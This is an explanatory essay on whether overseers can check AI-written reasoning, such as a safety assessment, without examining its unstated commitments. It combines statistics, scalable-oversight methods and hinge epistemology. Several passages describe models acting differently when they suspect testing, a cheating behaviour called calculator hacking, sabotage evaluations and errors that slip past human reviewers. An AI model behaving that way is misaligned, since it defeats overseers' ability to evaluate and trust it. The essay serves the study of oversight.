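# Can overseers check an AI's reasoning without examining the background commitments it relies on?

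## What is a background commitment, and what does it mean to check reasoning?

Besides answers, AI systems now produce arguments, such as proofs, research reports and assessments of whether another AI system is safe to release. The overseer is the person, model or institution responsible for deciding whether to rely on them. A background commitment is anything a piece of reasoning depends on to support its conclusion but gives no argument for. An overseer can read an argument line by line, find no errors, and still accept a false conclusion because a background commitment was false.

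### A safety assessment with correct arithmetic

Suppose an AI system writes a safety assessment of a new model. It reports that the model did nothing harmful in 10,000 test episodes and concludes with 95% confidence that the rate of harm in use is below 3 in 10,000.

The example is invented, but AI agents already do related work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to reduce unwanted behaviour such as deception, and the best of their methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents to increasingly take over assembling "overall safety assessments".

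The arithmetic in the example is right. If every episode carries the same chance p of harm, and the episodes are independent, then the probability of seeing no harm in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives p ≈ 0.0002995. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 10,000 episodes would be less than one in twenty. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

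The episodes were tests, so they don't by themselves support a claim about the model "in use". Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean test result sets no upper limit on harm in deployment without a "linking assumption" about how the tests relate to real use. Harm might occur only in situations that make up a tiny share of the tests but nearly all of deployment, in which case the tests would come back clean even though the model was dangerous.

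Even a careful attempt to build the link can fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. But for one kind of cheating, which they call calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They attributed the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. The measured rate, about 0.035%, would exceed the ceiling in the example.

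The assessment also depends on the model behaving the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and there is evidence that models often suspect they are being tested. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), if a model can reliably tell tests from deployment by features that are rare in the tests, its behaviour in the tests reveals little about the risk in deployment.

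The grader, whether a person or a program, must also be able to recognise harm, because one that can't would report zero cases even if harm had occurred. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, met a version of this problem at the UK AI Security Institute. They looked for signs that four models would sabotage safety research and found none. Their automated grader flagged some transcripts, but every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. With no confirmed cases of sabotage, they found the grader hard to tune, so they relied on human reading. Medicine has the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool clinical studies, advises checking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a result is "zero events".

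### Three tasks that go by the name of checking

An overseer who agrees to "check" this assessment might be agreeing to any of three jobs.

One way to check reasoning is to decide whether the conclusion follows if the background commitments hold. This gives a conditional verdict. If the tests resemble real use, the model behaves the same when it suspects a test, and the grader recognises harm, then the rate is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. A short calculation is enough to reach that verdict, but it doesn't show whether any of the three conditions is true.

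Another job is to find out what the commitments are, and here the list given so far is too short. A statistician would add independence. Suppose the testers wrote 400 templates and made 25 variants of each. Variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together, so 10,000 episodes carry less information than 10,000 separate ones. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation among them. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 episodes are then worth roughly 2,900, and the ceiling rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. (Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.)

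Someone who had been in the room might instead ask whether an operator stopped any of the episodes early. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a work on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends caution about such episodes, since nobody saw how they would have ended. Counting each one as harmful gives a conservative limit. If operators had stopped a dozen of the 10,000 episodes, the limit would rise to about 0.19%, more than six times the figure in the assessment. Nothing in the assessment's text would alert a reader to ask about early stops, or show when the list of commitments was complete.

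The remaining step is to decide whether the commitments are true, which usually takes evidence from outside the argument. Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts because they measured the same behaviours again after release. Such a check isn't available for severe harms because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put an advanced AI into situations where it could do serious damage just to see whether it does.

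An overseer can do one of these jobs well and another badly. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe that most research on AI oversight has measured whether judges reach the right verdict on a solution, and has paid far less attention to whether they find what is wrong with it. Their collection of expert-annotated solutions includes a set of arguments that correctly label a computer program as right or wrong but fail to identify the real errors. An overseer could similarly reject the safety assessment because 10,000 episodes sounds like too few. That might be the right decision about the model, but the same overseer would then accept a second assessment with 100,000 episodes and the same blind grader.

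### Four kinds of commitment

The commitments in the example differ in kind, and the differences affect how an overseer could find them.

The most familiar kind of background commitment is an unstated premise. The AI could have written "The test episodes resemble real use", but it didn't. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise an enthymeme, and work such as *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) aims to recover the missing premise. Once someone writes the premise out, others can dispute it like any other claim.

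Standards of evidence determine how much support is enough. The assessment uses 95% confidence and gives no reason for the choice. At 99%, the same clean run would give a ceiling of about 0.046%. Kaur proposes deriving the standard from what is at stake. For example, a regulator might consider an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially think an elevated rate of harm and a rate half as high are equally likely. That regulator would need 9,204 clean trials to rule out an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 to rule out one of 1 in 10,000. The assessment's 10,000 episodes would therefore be enough to rule out the first rate but far too few to rule out the second.

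Rules of inference permit the step from evidence to conclusion. The AI's rule is to reject any rate of harm that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Another rule is to take the initial odds that the model is dangerous and multiply them by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the clean run is if the model is dangerous with how probable it is if the model is acceptable. Suppose a dangerous model has a harm rate of 0.03% and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.015%. Ten thousand clean episodes then multiply the odds of danger by about 0.22, so a reader who started at even odds would still give the dangerous rate a chance of about 18%. Both calculations are correct, but "95% confidence" describes how often a procedure errs over many uses, while the 18% is a degree of belief about this model. Anyone who treats the confidence level as a degree of belief is relying on a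 rule that the assessment never mentions.

Dispositions of the AI that wrote the assessment are harder to classify, because the text doesn't state them. Its training may have left it with a tendency to sort borderline outputs as harmless, or to stop looking for problems once the results look presentable. A reader can't recover such a tendency by filling gaps in the text, since it affects which evidence the AI includes. "Commitment" is a slightly strained word for this, but the conclusion depends on the disposition just as it depends on an unstated premise, because it loses its support if the tendency causes the AI to err.

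There are reasons to take dispositions seriously. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems on human approval, the mistakes that survive are mostly those human reviewers are least likely to catch. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared how well language models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear trend of explanation catching up with detection as models grew larger, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. Those models are now old, so the gap between detection and explanation may have changed in size.

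### The judge's own commitments

In an oversight method, the judge is the person or model that gives the verdict on a piece of reasoning. Judges have background commitments of their own. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots among the ways human judges may introduce systematic error. An error is systematic when a judge makes it repeatedly on a certain kind of question, so asking again does not remove it.

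When the judge's commitments differ from the AI's, the judge can at least notice the difference. A judge who believes that models behave differently when tested will question the safety assessment. But the judge may be the one who is wrong, and may reject a sound assessment because of a mistaken belief about graders or statistics.

When an overseer shares the background commitments an argument relies on, the argument looks complete. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely supposed light to travel through. A referee of that period would hardly have asked an author to defend it. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Something similar could happen between people and AI systems, because an AI that learns from flawed human judgements will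 tend to make errors that human reviewers also miss. Sharing commitments is not itself a fault, since most shared commitments are presumably true, and some may have to stay fixed for any doubt or testing to take place at all. Philosophers writing on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* call these fixed commitments hinges.

### What the judge sees in four oversight methods

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a judge supervise AI systems on tasks the judge could not assess unaided. Much of this research is about training models on the judge's verdicts. The methods differ in what the judge sees, and so in which commitments the judge could notice.

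In step checking, the judge sees the problem and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each line of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, and used the labels only up to the first incorrect step. A judge checking the safety assessment this way would see lines with the episode count and the calculation, but no line about the grader.

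In critique, the judge sees the answer together with a model's written account of what is wrong with it. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people who had such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people without them. For the safety assessment, a useful critique might point out that nobody had tested the grader on known examples of harm.

Debate puts two AI systems against each other. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The judge sees only one of the many lines of argument that the debaters could have pursued. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton,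 Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the debaters also had room to think before arguing, and the judge never saw that thinking. Some later versions are less adversarial. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution and a critic either agrees or disagrees with it.

In consultancy, the comparison method, a single AI argues for one answer, and the judge, who can usually ask it questions, decides whether to accept that answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using human experts whom they assigned to the wrong answer half the time. Their judges saw the expert's arguments and short quotations from a story, but never the full story. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it would have chosen anyway. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive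 Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. An overseer who has the safety assessment and can question only the AI that wrote it is in a similar position. The grader comes up only if that AI mentions it or the overseer thinks to ask.

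## Does every judgement of reasoning rest on something that is not judged?

Writing out an unstated premise opens it to dispute, but an argument's background commitments can't all be removed by writing out everything it needs. Lewis Carroll showed why this fails for rules of inference in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895).

### A rule of inference is not another premise

Carroll, an Oxford logician as well as the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, wrote the piece as a comic dialogue. It drew no replies in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), but it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic. Achilles has in his notebook two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

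- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet the claim that Z follows from them, and it challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant the missing claim:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

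The Tortoise agrees, as soon as Achilles has written C down. Now it accepts A, B and C. But a reader could accept all three and still not see that Z follows from the three together, so Achilles needs a further line:

- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D as well, and then asks for E. When the narrator passes by again some months later, the two are still at work. Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

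Each added line (C₁, C₂ and so on) has the form "if A, B and all the earlier added lines are true, then Z is true". The list never ends because each new line gives the Tortoise another statement to accept, while Achilles wants it to infer Z from the statements it accepts. However long the list gets, a reader who has accepted every line still has to draw the conclusion.

Adding C changes which rule the reader needs. The step from A and B to Z applies a general statement to a particular triangle. With C in the notebook, the reader can instead use modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q". But D, E and all the later lines only require modus ponens again. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual moral that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms.

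The regress shows only that anyone who reasons must at some point apply a rule without first adding it to the list of things they accept. It gives no reason to doubt the inference about the triangle, and Achilles may well be right to dismiss a reader who rejects C.

Modus ponens can be proved, but applying the proof to an argument requires modus ponens. By the standard definition, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So whenever "P" and "if P, then Q" are both true, "Q" is true too. To use that result on a particular argument, one has to reason by modus ponens that if both premises are true then the conclusion is true, that both premises are true, and that the conclusion is therefore true. The proof may reassure people who already reason this way, but the Tortoise can accept it as another premise and still not accept the conclusion.

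### Three ways a chain of reasons can go

Greek sceptics raised a more general version of the problem, which philosophers often call Agrippa's trilemma. Suppose someone gives a reason for a claim, and a sceptic asks for a reason for that reason, and so on. The answers can go on for ever, return to something already said, or stop at something for which the speaker has no reason.

A person who counts 26 books on a shelf might trust the count because their eyesight is good, and believe their eyesight is good because an optician tested it last month. If asked to justify relying on the test, they might go on finding new reasons about opticians, charts and the reliability of records. They might say that the optician must have been right, since they can see the books perfectly well. Or they might say that their eyes are obviously fine and stop there. The sceptic objects to all three replies. In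 an endless series, each reason depends on the next for support that is never supplied. The circular argument assumes what is in question. The stopping point looks arbitrary, because someone else could have stopped at the opposite claim.

Many philosophers have accepted that the chain stops and have looked for a stopping place that is not arbitrary. G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought it stopped at things we know. In *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard recount his argument that if we know anything by way of something else, we must know at least one thing directly. His examples included that he had two hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. He could not prove these things, but he thought it absurd to suggest that he did not know them.

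Ludwig Wittgenstein agreed with Moore that such things are certain but denied that they are knowledge. He thought a person who claims to know something should be ready to give compelling grounds for it, and Moore had no grounds more compelling than the claims themselves. In his view, the chain of reasons ends in something nobody has established.

### Testing within a system

Wittgenstein worked this out in notebooks he kept from late 1949 until two days before his death in April 1951, after conversations about Moore with the philosopher Norman Malcolm. He never edited them. His literary executors selected the remarks that appeared as *On Certainty* in 1969, and in the 2025 edition P. M. S. Hacker restores passages they left out. The remarks are short, tentative and sometimes in conflict with each other, which is one reason philosophers still disagree about how to interpret them.

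The most general of them is §105, where Wittgenstein writes that all testing of a hypothesis, whether the result counts for or against it, "takes place already within a system". He describes the system as "the element in which arguments have their life", rather than a more or less arbitrary starting point for them. An observation can test a claim only if the person testing it has some idea of what would count for the claim, what would count against it, and which of two conflicting observations to trust.

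In §163 he gives the example of historians, who check the story of Napoleon but not whether every report about him rests on forgery or deceived senses. To check that, they would need documents or witnesses, but they could not rely on any of these while all of them were under suspicion.

In §§341 to 343, Wittgenstein writes that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, like the hinges on which a door turns. He says that this belongs to the "logic" of scientific investigation. In his view, testing works only while something else stays fixed: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." Unlimited time would therefore not allow an investigator to test everything. This is why he rejects the more modest explanation that we make do with assumptions only because we can't investigate everything.

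Wright (2004) gives an example of a hinge in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*. You count thirteen satsumas and seven bananas in a bowl that holds no other fruit, then count all the fruit together and get twenty-one. Each count seemed careful, and nobody seemed to touch the bowl. You conclude that you miscounted or that another piece of fruit got in somehow, not that thirteen and seven might make twenty-one. You use the arithmetic to interpret the evidence, so you don't treat the evidence as a reason to doubt the arithmetic.

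The belief that one has two hands can play a similar part. Wittgenstein writes in §250 that, under normal conditions, his having two hands is as certain as anything he could produce in evidence for it. Someone who looked down and saw no hands would therefore suspect their eyes first. But after surgery on a badly damaged hand, whether a patient still has two hands is an ordinary question, and looking is a good way to answer it.

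The propositions people treat as fixed can also change. Wittgenstein took it as certain that nobody had ever been to the moon, which became false in 1969. He compares such propositions to a river-bed, which guides the water but can shift, and remarks in §98 that the same proposition may be tested at one time and serve as a rule of testing at another.

Other cases look more permanent. Wright uses the term "Proper Hinges" for propositions such as "the earth has existed for many years past" and "physical objects continue to exist when unperceived". We can easily describe an experience that would seem to show that someone had lost a hand, but it is much harder to say what would count as evidence that the world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils, archives and apparent memories, since everything would look exactly as it does now. For the same reason, the fossils and archives can't show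 that it didn't. They are evidence about the past only for someone who already accepts that there was one.

### Why no evaluation can cover everything at once

Pritchard (2019), in *Skepticism and Epistemic Angst, Redux*, argues that rational evaluation is local by its nature, so nobody can question all of their commitments at once. In everyday life people question one thing at a time, but they can always widen the question. Someone who doubts a witness can go on to doubt eyewitnesses in general, and then memory. Nothing in ordinary practice marks where this must end, so it is natural to suppose, contrary to Pritchard, that a determined enough thinker could question all of their commitments together.

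One way to reconstruct the argument is this:

1. A reason for or against a claim has to be more certain than the claim.
2. Hinges are commitments of which we are as certain as we can be of anything.
3. So nobody can have a reason for a hinge, because anything they offered would be no more certain than the hinge. Nobody can rationally believe a hinge, if that means believing it on the strength of reasons.
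4. Nor can anybody have a reason against a hinge, because they would be less certain of the supposed reason and would give that up first. So nobody can rationally doubt a hinge.
5. Nobody can evaluate anything rationally without having some hinges.
6. So every rational evaluation leaves some commitments unevaluated, and nobody can evaluate all of their commitments at once.

Steps 3 and 4 take the argument from a fact about certainty to a conclusion about reasons. Pritchard describes hinges both as optimally certain and as unresponsive to reasons, and the principle in the first premise, which generalises Wittgenstein's remark about his hands, supplies a link between the two. The principle is plausible for that example. If I am surer that I have hands than that my eyes are working, then the sight of my hands tells me more about my eyes than about my hands. (Critics have disputed several parts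 of the argument, including the claim that nobody could rationally doubt a hinge.)

The fifth premise depends on Pritchard's claim that the many particular hinges all express one general certainty, that one is not "radically and fundamentally in error", which he calls the über hinge commitment. Reasons would not help a person who lacked it, since any reason they thought of would come from the senses, memory and judgement they did not trust. A particular hinge is this general certainty applied to a person's beliefs and situation. Doubting in ordinary conditions that one has hands would mean doubting nearly everything else, which is why that proposition is a hinge and a belief about the date of a battle is not.

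On this account, real doubt shows in what people do. Descartes may have written that he doubted everything, but he presumably still reached for his pen. The argument does not establish that hinges are true, and Pritchard says explicitly that even the über hinge commitment can be false. Someone who really came to doubt it might happen to be right, but they would have left "the realm of reasons" and could not have reached that doubt by reasoning.

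### What kind of thing is a hinge?

Philosophers who agree that something stays fixed when we judge reasoning still disagree about its status, which determines what a critic of a hinge could do.

Wright's account leaves a critic the most room to object. Someone who counts 26 books relies on their memory, on their eyes, and on the books not popping in and out of existence during the count. They could check any of these, but each check would depend on presuppositions that were no more secure, and a person who had to check every presupposition first would never start counting. Wright concludes that a responsible enquirer doesn't need evidence for all of them. We have an entitlement to a presupposition, a right to rely on it without evidence, if there is no existing evidence against it and if anyone who accepted a duty to justify it would take on an endless series of such duties, each concerned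 with the presuppositions of the one before.

A critic can therefore assess an entitlement by looking for specific evidence against the presupposition, because any such evidence ends the entitlement. But the critic can't treat the entitlement as a sign that the presupposition is true, since Wright says it has "no direct connection with the likelihood of its truth". Proper Hinges don't meet the second condition, because nobody knows how even to begin justifying them and so no series of justifications can start. Wright tentatively suggests extending entitlement to them on the ground that no rational agent could do without them, but he worries that a principle loose enough to cover the external world might also cover the existence of God.

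Coliva (2020, *In Quest of a Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology*) objects that a warrant with no bearing on truth looks like a practical reason for carrying on. It also seems close to the explanation Wittgenstein rejects in §343 of *On Certainty*, that we settle for assumptions because we have to start somewhere. On her reading of Wittgenstein's book, hinges have to be in place for anyone to justify anything, and are themselves neither justified nor unjustified.

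Coliva's own position, as Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard describe it, builds on this by widening the idea of rationality. The rules of a game are part of the game although no player makes them as a move. In the same way, the assumption that there is an external world is part of being rational although no evidence supports it. On this view, there can be no evidence for or against such an assumption. A critic could still ask whether gathering evidence really requires it, and an assumption that failed this test would not be a hinge. The test is demanding enough that Coliva does not count "I have two hands" as a genuine hinge, since people could go on gathering evidence about the world without it.

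Moyal-Sharrock, who wrote the first half of the book with Pritchard, thinks all of this starts from a mistake, because a hinge is a way of acting and not a proposition. A patient with an injured hand holds it out and says where it hurts, and the doctor examines it. Both are certain that it is a hand, and their certainty consists in how they behave. If the patient announced "This is a hand", the doctor would be baffled. When philosophers put hinges into words for their own purposes, the words express something like a rule.

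On this reading hinges are rules, and rules are not true or false, so a critic has nothing to test. A hinge can still fall out of use. People once took it for granted that nobody had been to the moon. When they stopped, it was more like dropping an obsolete rule than refuting a claim. The same sentence can be a hinge in one situation and an ordinary factual claim in another. Moyal-Sharrock cites Wittgenstein's remark that you can't measure a yardstick while you are using it to measure a table.

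This reading fits Carroll's regress very well. Achilles goes wrong by turning something the Tortoise should do into another premise for it to accept, and a hinge that consists in acting would never have been written in the notebook. The reading fits the example of the hands less well. If I see no hands and distrust my eyes, I do so because what I seem to see conflicts with my having hands, and it is hard to describe that conflict without treating "I have hands" as something that could be true or false. Coliva makes the related point that hinges keep some descriptive content, since together they make up a picture of the world.

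Pritchard tries to keep both the content and the connection with action. On his view, a hinge commitment is a commitment to a particular proposition. He accepts that it is a belief in the loose, everyday sense, but not in the sense that matters for knowledge. People cannot go on believing something in that stricter sense once they recognise that they have no reason to think it true, whereas hinge certainty survives that recognition. For example, someone persuaded that they have no grounds for thinking they have hands will still go on using them. Pritchard also denies that the attitude is a matter of trust, as it is for Wright. In the book with Moyal-Sharrock, he points out that a person can trust in something while remaining agnostic about whether it is true, and nobody is agnostic about whether they have hands.

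It follows that nobody can assess a commitment while it is a hinge for them. But the proposition can stop being a hinge when the person's other beliefs change, and then evidence bears on it in the usual way. Pritchard imagines a child born today who lives to see space travel become so easy that people might take a trip without noticing. For that person, "I have never been to the moon" would become an ordinary belief, like the belief that one has never visited a certain town.

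### Two claims about what goes unexamined

These arguments bear on two claims that are easy to confuse:

- For every evaluation, there is some commitment that the evaluation leaves unexamined.
- There is some commitment that every evaluation leaves unexamined.

If every evaluation left the same commitment unexamined, every evaluation would leave something out. But if every evaluation leaves something out, it doesn't follow that they all leave out the same commitment, just as every book having an author doesn't mean that one author wrote them all.

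Wright allows that people can investigate at least some of the presuppositions of an enquiry, but adds that the new investigation will have presuppositions of its own. The person with the bookshelf could check their memory against a photograph, relying on the camera. On another day they could check the camera by photographing a familiar room, relying on their memory. These checks show only that the memory is good if the camera is, and that the camera is good if the memory is. Offering them together as a complete justification would be circular. They are still worth making, because either could reveal a mistake. If the photograph had shown 31 books, the person would have learned that something they relied on was wrong.

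Most of the case set out here supports only the claim that every evaluation leaves something unexamined. Carroll's regress shows that each inference uses a rule that isn't among its premises, but it doesn't put any particular rule beyond criticism. Intuitionist mathematicians, for instance, examined the rule that leads from "it is false that P is false" to "P" and gave it up, relying on other rules to do so. Modus ponens may be harder to examine this way, since an argument against it would probably have to use it, but that would be a special feature of modus ponens. The trilemma allows different chains of reasons to stop in different places. Wittgenstein's remarks about the moon and his hands concern things that people have tested in other circumstances. Step 6 of the argument for locality implies that every evaluation leaves some commitments out, but not that they are always the same ones.

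The claim that some commitments can never be checked needs an argument about particular commitments. The candidates are all very general: Wright's Proper Hinges, Coliva's assumption of an external world, and the über hinge commitment, which on Pritchard's account never changes. There is no agreed list. In his book with Moyal-Sharrock, Pritchard argues that Wittgenstein regarded "There is an external world" as nonsense, so it could not be a hinge. Whatever the right list is, these arguments give no reason to include the honesty of a particular witness or the accuracy of a particular instrument. Someone relying on a witness can't check the witness at the same moment, but they or somebody else can do it later.

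## Can a background commitment be tested at all?

Overseers can check a witness later only if one evaluation can test what another relies on. The arguments about regress and hinges do not rule this out.

### The order of the quantifiers

Let T(e, c) mean that evaluation e tests commitment c. The claim that every evaluation assumes something is then

∀e ∃c ¬T(e, c)

and the claim that something escapes every evaluation is

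∃c ∀e ¬T(e, c)

When ∀e comes first, c can differ from one evaluation to the next, which is why "every evaluation assumes something" does not entail "something escapes every evaluation". Suppose a shopkeeper trusts a one-kilogram weight on Monday to test her scale, and trusts the scale on Tuesday to test the weight. If these are the only evaluations and the only commitments, each evaluation leaves one commitment untested, but neither commitment escapes both. It can therefore be true both that every evaluation assumes something and that for every commitment there is some evaluation that tests it:

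∀c ∃e T(e, c)

This is logically possible, but logic alone doesn't show that it is true. Testing each commitment in turn also isn't the same as testing them all together. If the weight is really 1.05 kg and the scale shows about 5% too little, the display reads 1.00 on both days, and the shopkeeper detects neither error. If it read 1.10, she would know that at least one of the two was wrong, but not which. To find out, she would need something else, such as a litre of water, and would then be relying on the accuracy of the measuring jug.

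### Revising one commitment at a time

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never put it into dry dock. The sailors can replace any plank as long as they stand on others.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that no statement is immune to revision. On his view, we test our beliefs against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, logic requires us to give up some belief but doesn't determine which one. Quine included the laws of logic among the statements we could revise. He pointed out that some people had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by dropping the law that either a statement or its negation is true.

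Quine accepted that if a failed prediction never singles out one belief, a person can keep any belief by giving up others. A shopkeeper determined to trust her weight can blame the scale, then the jug, then the water. So people who could revise a commitment haven't necessarily tested it. To test it, they also need to decide beforehand which result would count against it, and then keep to that decision.

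On Quine's picture, a hinge differs from an ordinary belief only in degree. Giving up the belief that the earth is very old would disturb far more of our other beliefs than giving up a date in a history book. Pritchard thinks that Wittgenstein wanted to remove this picture, and that hinges differ from other commitments in kind. The dispute matters less for commitments such as the belief that a grader is accurate, which nobody on either side would call a hinge.

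### Default and challenge

Any belief could come up for revision, but that doesn't settle when someone ought to revise it. In *Problems of Knowledge* (2001), the philosopher Michael Williams contrasts two answers. One is that people are entitled to a belief only if they already have grounds for it. The other, which he defends, is that they are entitled to it by default, until someone gives a specific reason to think that it is false or that they formed it unreliably. He compares the first view to a court that presumes guilt and the second to a court that presumes innocence.

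On Williams's view, a sceptic who merely asks the person who counted 26 books "How do you know your eyesight is good?" hasn't yet challenged the count. "You aren't wearing your glasses" would be a challenge, and the person would then have to answer it or count again. The sceptic's regress starts only if every bare request for a reason creates a duty to give one. A challenge has background commitments too, such as that the person needs glasses, and the person can challenge those in turn.

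Ziobrowski, in *Struktury uzasadniania*, a Polish series on the structure of justification, considers Williams's account novel and valuable but doubts whether it correctly shows what that structure should be. One reason for doubt is that default entitlement works well only where people raise challenges when they are needed. If nobody thinks to ask whether operators stopped any episodes early, the overseer of the safety assessment is entitled by default to rely on a limit that may be far too low. Williams's account explains why the overseer has done nothing wrong, but not how likely anyone is to find the mistake.

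### A man with reason to doubt a hinge

Perhaps some commitments are so general that no challenge to them could be rational. Pritchard holds this about the über hinge commitment, which is that one is not radically in error. But in *Epistemic norms, closure, and No-Belief hinge epistemology*, Simion, Schnurr and Gordon (2019) describe a man who seems to have good reason to doubt it.

George is an unhappy accountant. One morning he wakes up in a five-star hotel, where strangers ask for his autograph and tell him he is a film star. He doesn't believe them, but after several months he starts to think that his old life was a bad dream. Fifteen years later he wakes up in his old bed, and nobody there believes his story. After two uneasy years he wakes up as a film star again. By now, the authors argue, George would be irrational not to lose some confidence that things are as they appear. If so,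 that background commitment ought to respond to evidence.

Pritchard replies to a shorter example of theirs, in which a teenager takes *The Matrix* for a documentary and wonders whether it is rational to believe in the world as she thinks of it. He isn't convinced that her doubt is genuine, and adds that if it is, the commitment was not a hinge for her. This is a fair answer about commitments such as having two hands, which he already accepts can change with circumstances. But it makes his position hard to refute by example, since any commitment that someone really doubts doesn't count as a hinge for that person. He also can't give this answer about the über hinge, because on his account it never changes.

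Pritchard gives another reply to that in answering a different critic, Xiaoxing Zhang. Zhang imagines a man whose hands vanish and whose bed turns into a river, and similar events continue until no physical object he knew remains. Pritchard grants that such events could indicate that the über hinge commitment is false, but repeats that nobody could genuinely doubt it and still be reasoning.

George does seem to keep reasoning. He compares the two lives, questions other people and notices that both stories can't be true. But he relies on his memory of both lives and his ability to recognise a conflict, so he hasn't doubted everything. He may only doubt whether his senses have been broadly reliable. If so, the example doesn't challenge the über hinge. It is still evidence against the idea that very general commitments can't face contrary evidence, because Coliva counts "Our senses are broadly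 reliable" as a hinge.

A defender of hinges might answer that George is allowed to keep his commitment in spite of the evidence, since without it he couldn't enquire into anything. Simion and colleagues compare this to permission to walk to King's Cross by way of the Champs-Élysées because an evil fairy will otherwise stop you from ever achieving anything again. If the permission outweighs George's evidence, they argue, he may believe both that he has always been rich and that he has always been poor. If it doesn't, his everyday beliefs remain unjustified and the commitment supports no enquiry. So needing a commitment in order to enquire doesn't seem to be a good reason to ignore evidence against it.

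### Must a reason be more certain than what it supports?

Pritchard's case for locality seemed to depend on the principle that a reason must be more certain than the claim it bears on. Jope (2019) argues in *Closure, credence and rationality* that this principle can't be right for deduction.

"This is a red ball" entails "This is a ball". Suppose you give a probability of 0.7 to the thing being a red ball and 0.2 to its being a ball of some other colour. You are then committed to a probability of 0.9 that it is a ball. In general, if p entails q, every way for p to be true is also a way for q to be true, so

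P(p) ≤ P(q)

If a reason had to be more certain than what it supports, no valid deduction from a single premise would ever give anyone a reason to believe its conclusion.

Jope also considers a weaker principle on Pritchard's behalf, that a reason to believe something must justify an increase in confidence. Nothing can do that for a proposition of which one is already as certain as possible. Jope rejects this principle too, using the example of a DNA test that places Smith at the scene of a crime. Smith remembers being there, so the result makes him no surer of it, but it is still a reason to believe that he was there.

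These principles matter because of closure, the principle that if you know something and competently deduce a consequence from it, you know the consequence too. "I am sitting at my desk" entails "I am not a bodiless brain in a vat", so if closure holds, someone who knows the first seems able to deduce, and so know, that a sceptical story is false. Pritchard accepts closure but says it doesn't apply to hinges, because nobody can come to believe a hinge, in the strict sense of "believe", by deducing it. Jope objects that this claim has no support without the principle about certainty.

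Pritchard answers that he never held the principle. The passage Jope quotes explains Wittgenstein's remark about one particular proposition. On Pritchard's reading, Wittgenstein describes cases until the reader notices that some certainties play an unusual part in our thinking, rather than arguing from general principles. Pritchard adds that he once made the same mistake as Jope, by setting out Wittgenstein's reasoning as a general argument. But some of the principle may remain in his work. Gariazzo (2024), in *Against Pritchard’s refutation of epistemic relativism*, reports that in a 2021 paper Pritchard again allows one proposition to serve as a reason for or against another only if the person is more certain of the first.

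If Pritchard does give up the principle, his case rests on examples. These may well persuade people that something is odd about looking to see whether they have hands. But they offer no general way to tell whether an unfamiliar commitment is beyond testing.

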